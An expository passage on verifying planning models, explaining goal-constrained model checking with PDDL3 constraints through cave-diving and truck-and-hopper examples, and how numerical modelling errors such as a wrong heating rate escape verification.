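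### Checking the planning model

All these methods depend on a written description, which may be wrong. A *model checker*, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations, can look for some of these errors. But if the planning model is checked without a goal, the model checker can report sequences that no planner would return as plans. In a cave-diving problem from the 2014 International Planning Competition, divers use one oxygen tank per swim. A model checker can report a sequence in which a diver enters the cave with a single tank and is stranded. No plan would include this, because the goal is to photograph a location and return to the surface.

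*Goal-constrained verification* looks only for violations that occur on the way to the goal. For a safety property *p*, the model checker searches for a sequence in which *p* is false at some point and the goal is true at the end. It allows no actions after the goal is reached, so it doesn't report later hazards. A planner can do the same search with the PDDL3 constraint (sometime (not *p*)). It then searches for an unsafe plan, and finding one reveals a fault in the model.

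Searching for a plan that reaches the goal but violates *p* is useful when a modeler has tried to prevent hazards with preconditions. In the truck-and-hopper problem, five of the six actions needed an additional precondition. If the modeler forgets to require that the hopper be closed before the first truck leaves, the search can return a plan in which gravel falls into the empty bay. If an exhaustive search finds no such plan, every plan that stops on first reaching the goal satisfies *p*.

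That result covers one initial state and one goal, so start-up and shutdown need separate checks. The usual definition of a valid counterexample also excludes plans with unnecessary detours, but many planners return such plans, and a detour may cause the hazard. The search can take longer than an ordinary check because, after finding a violation, it still has to find a path to the goal.

Verification checks the model against a stated property, and both can be wrong about the plant. As with the broken vase, the planner cannot detect a hazard that depends on pressure if the model has no fact for pressure. Numerical errors are just as hard to detect from inside the model. Suppose the heating rate in the model is 2 °C a minute, but the vessel actually heats by 2.5 °C a minute. A plan that switches the heater off after nine minutes has a predicted peak of 98 °C and passes every check, but the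 vessel reaches 102.5 °C. The engineer has to measure the plant to find the range of possible rates. If the rate could be anywhere up to 2.5 °C a minute, the planner can require the heater to be off before minute 8, which keeps the vessel below 100 °C at any rate in that range.
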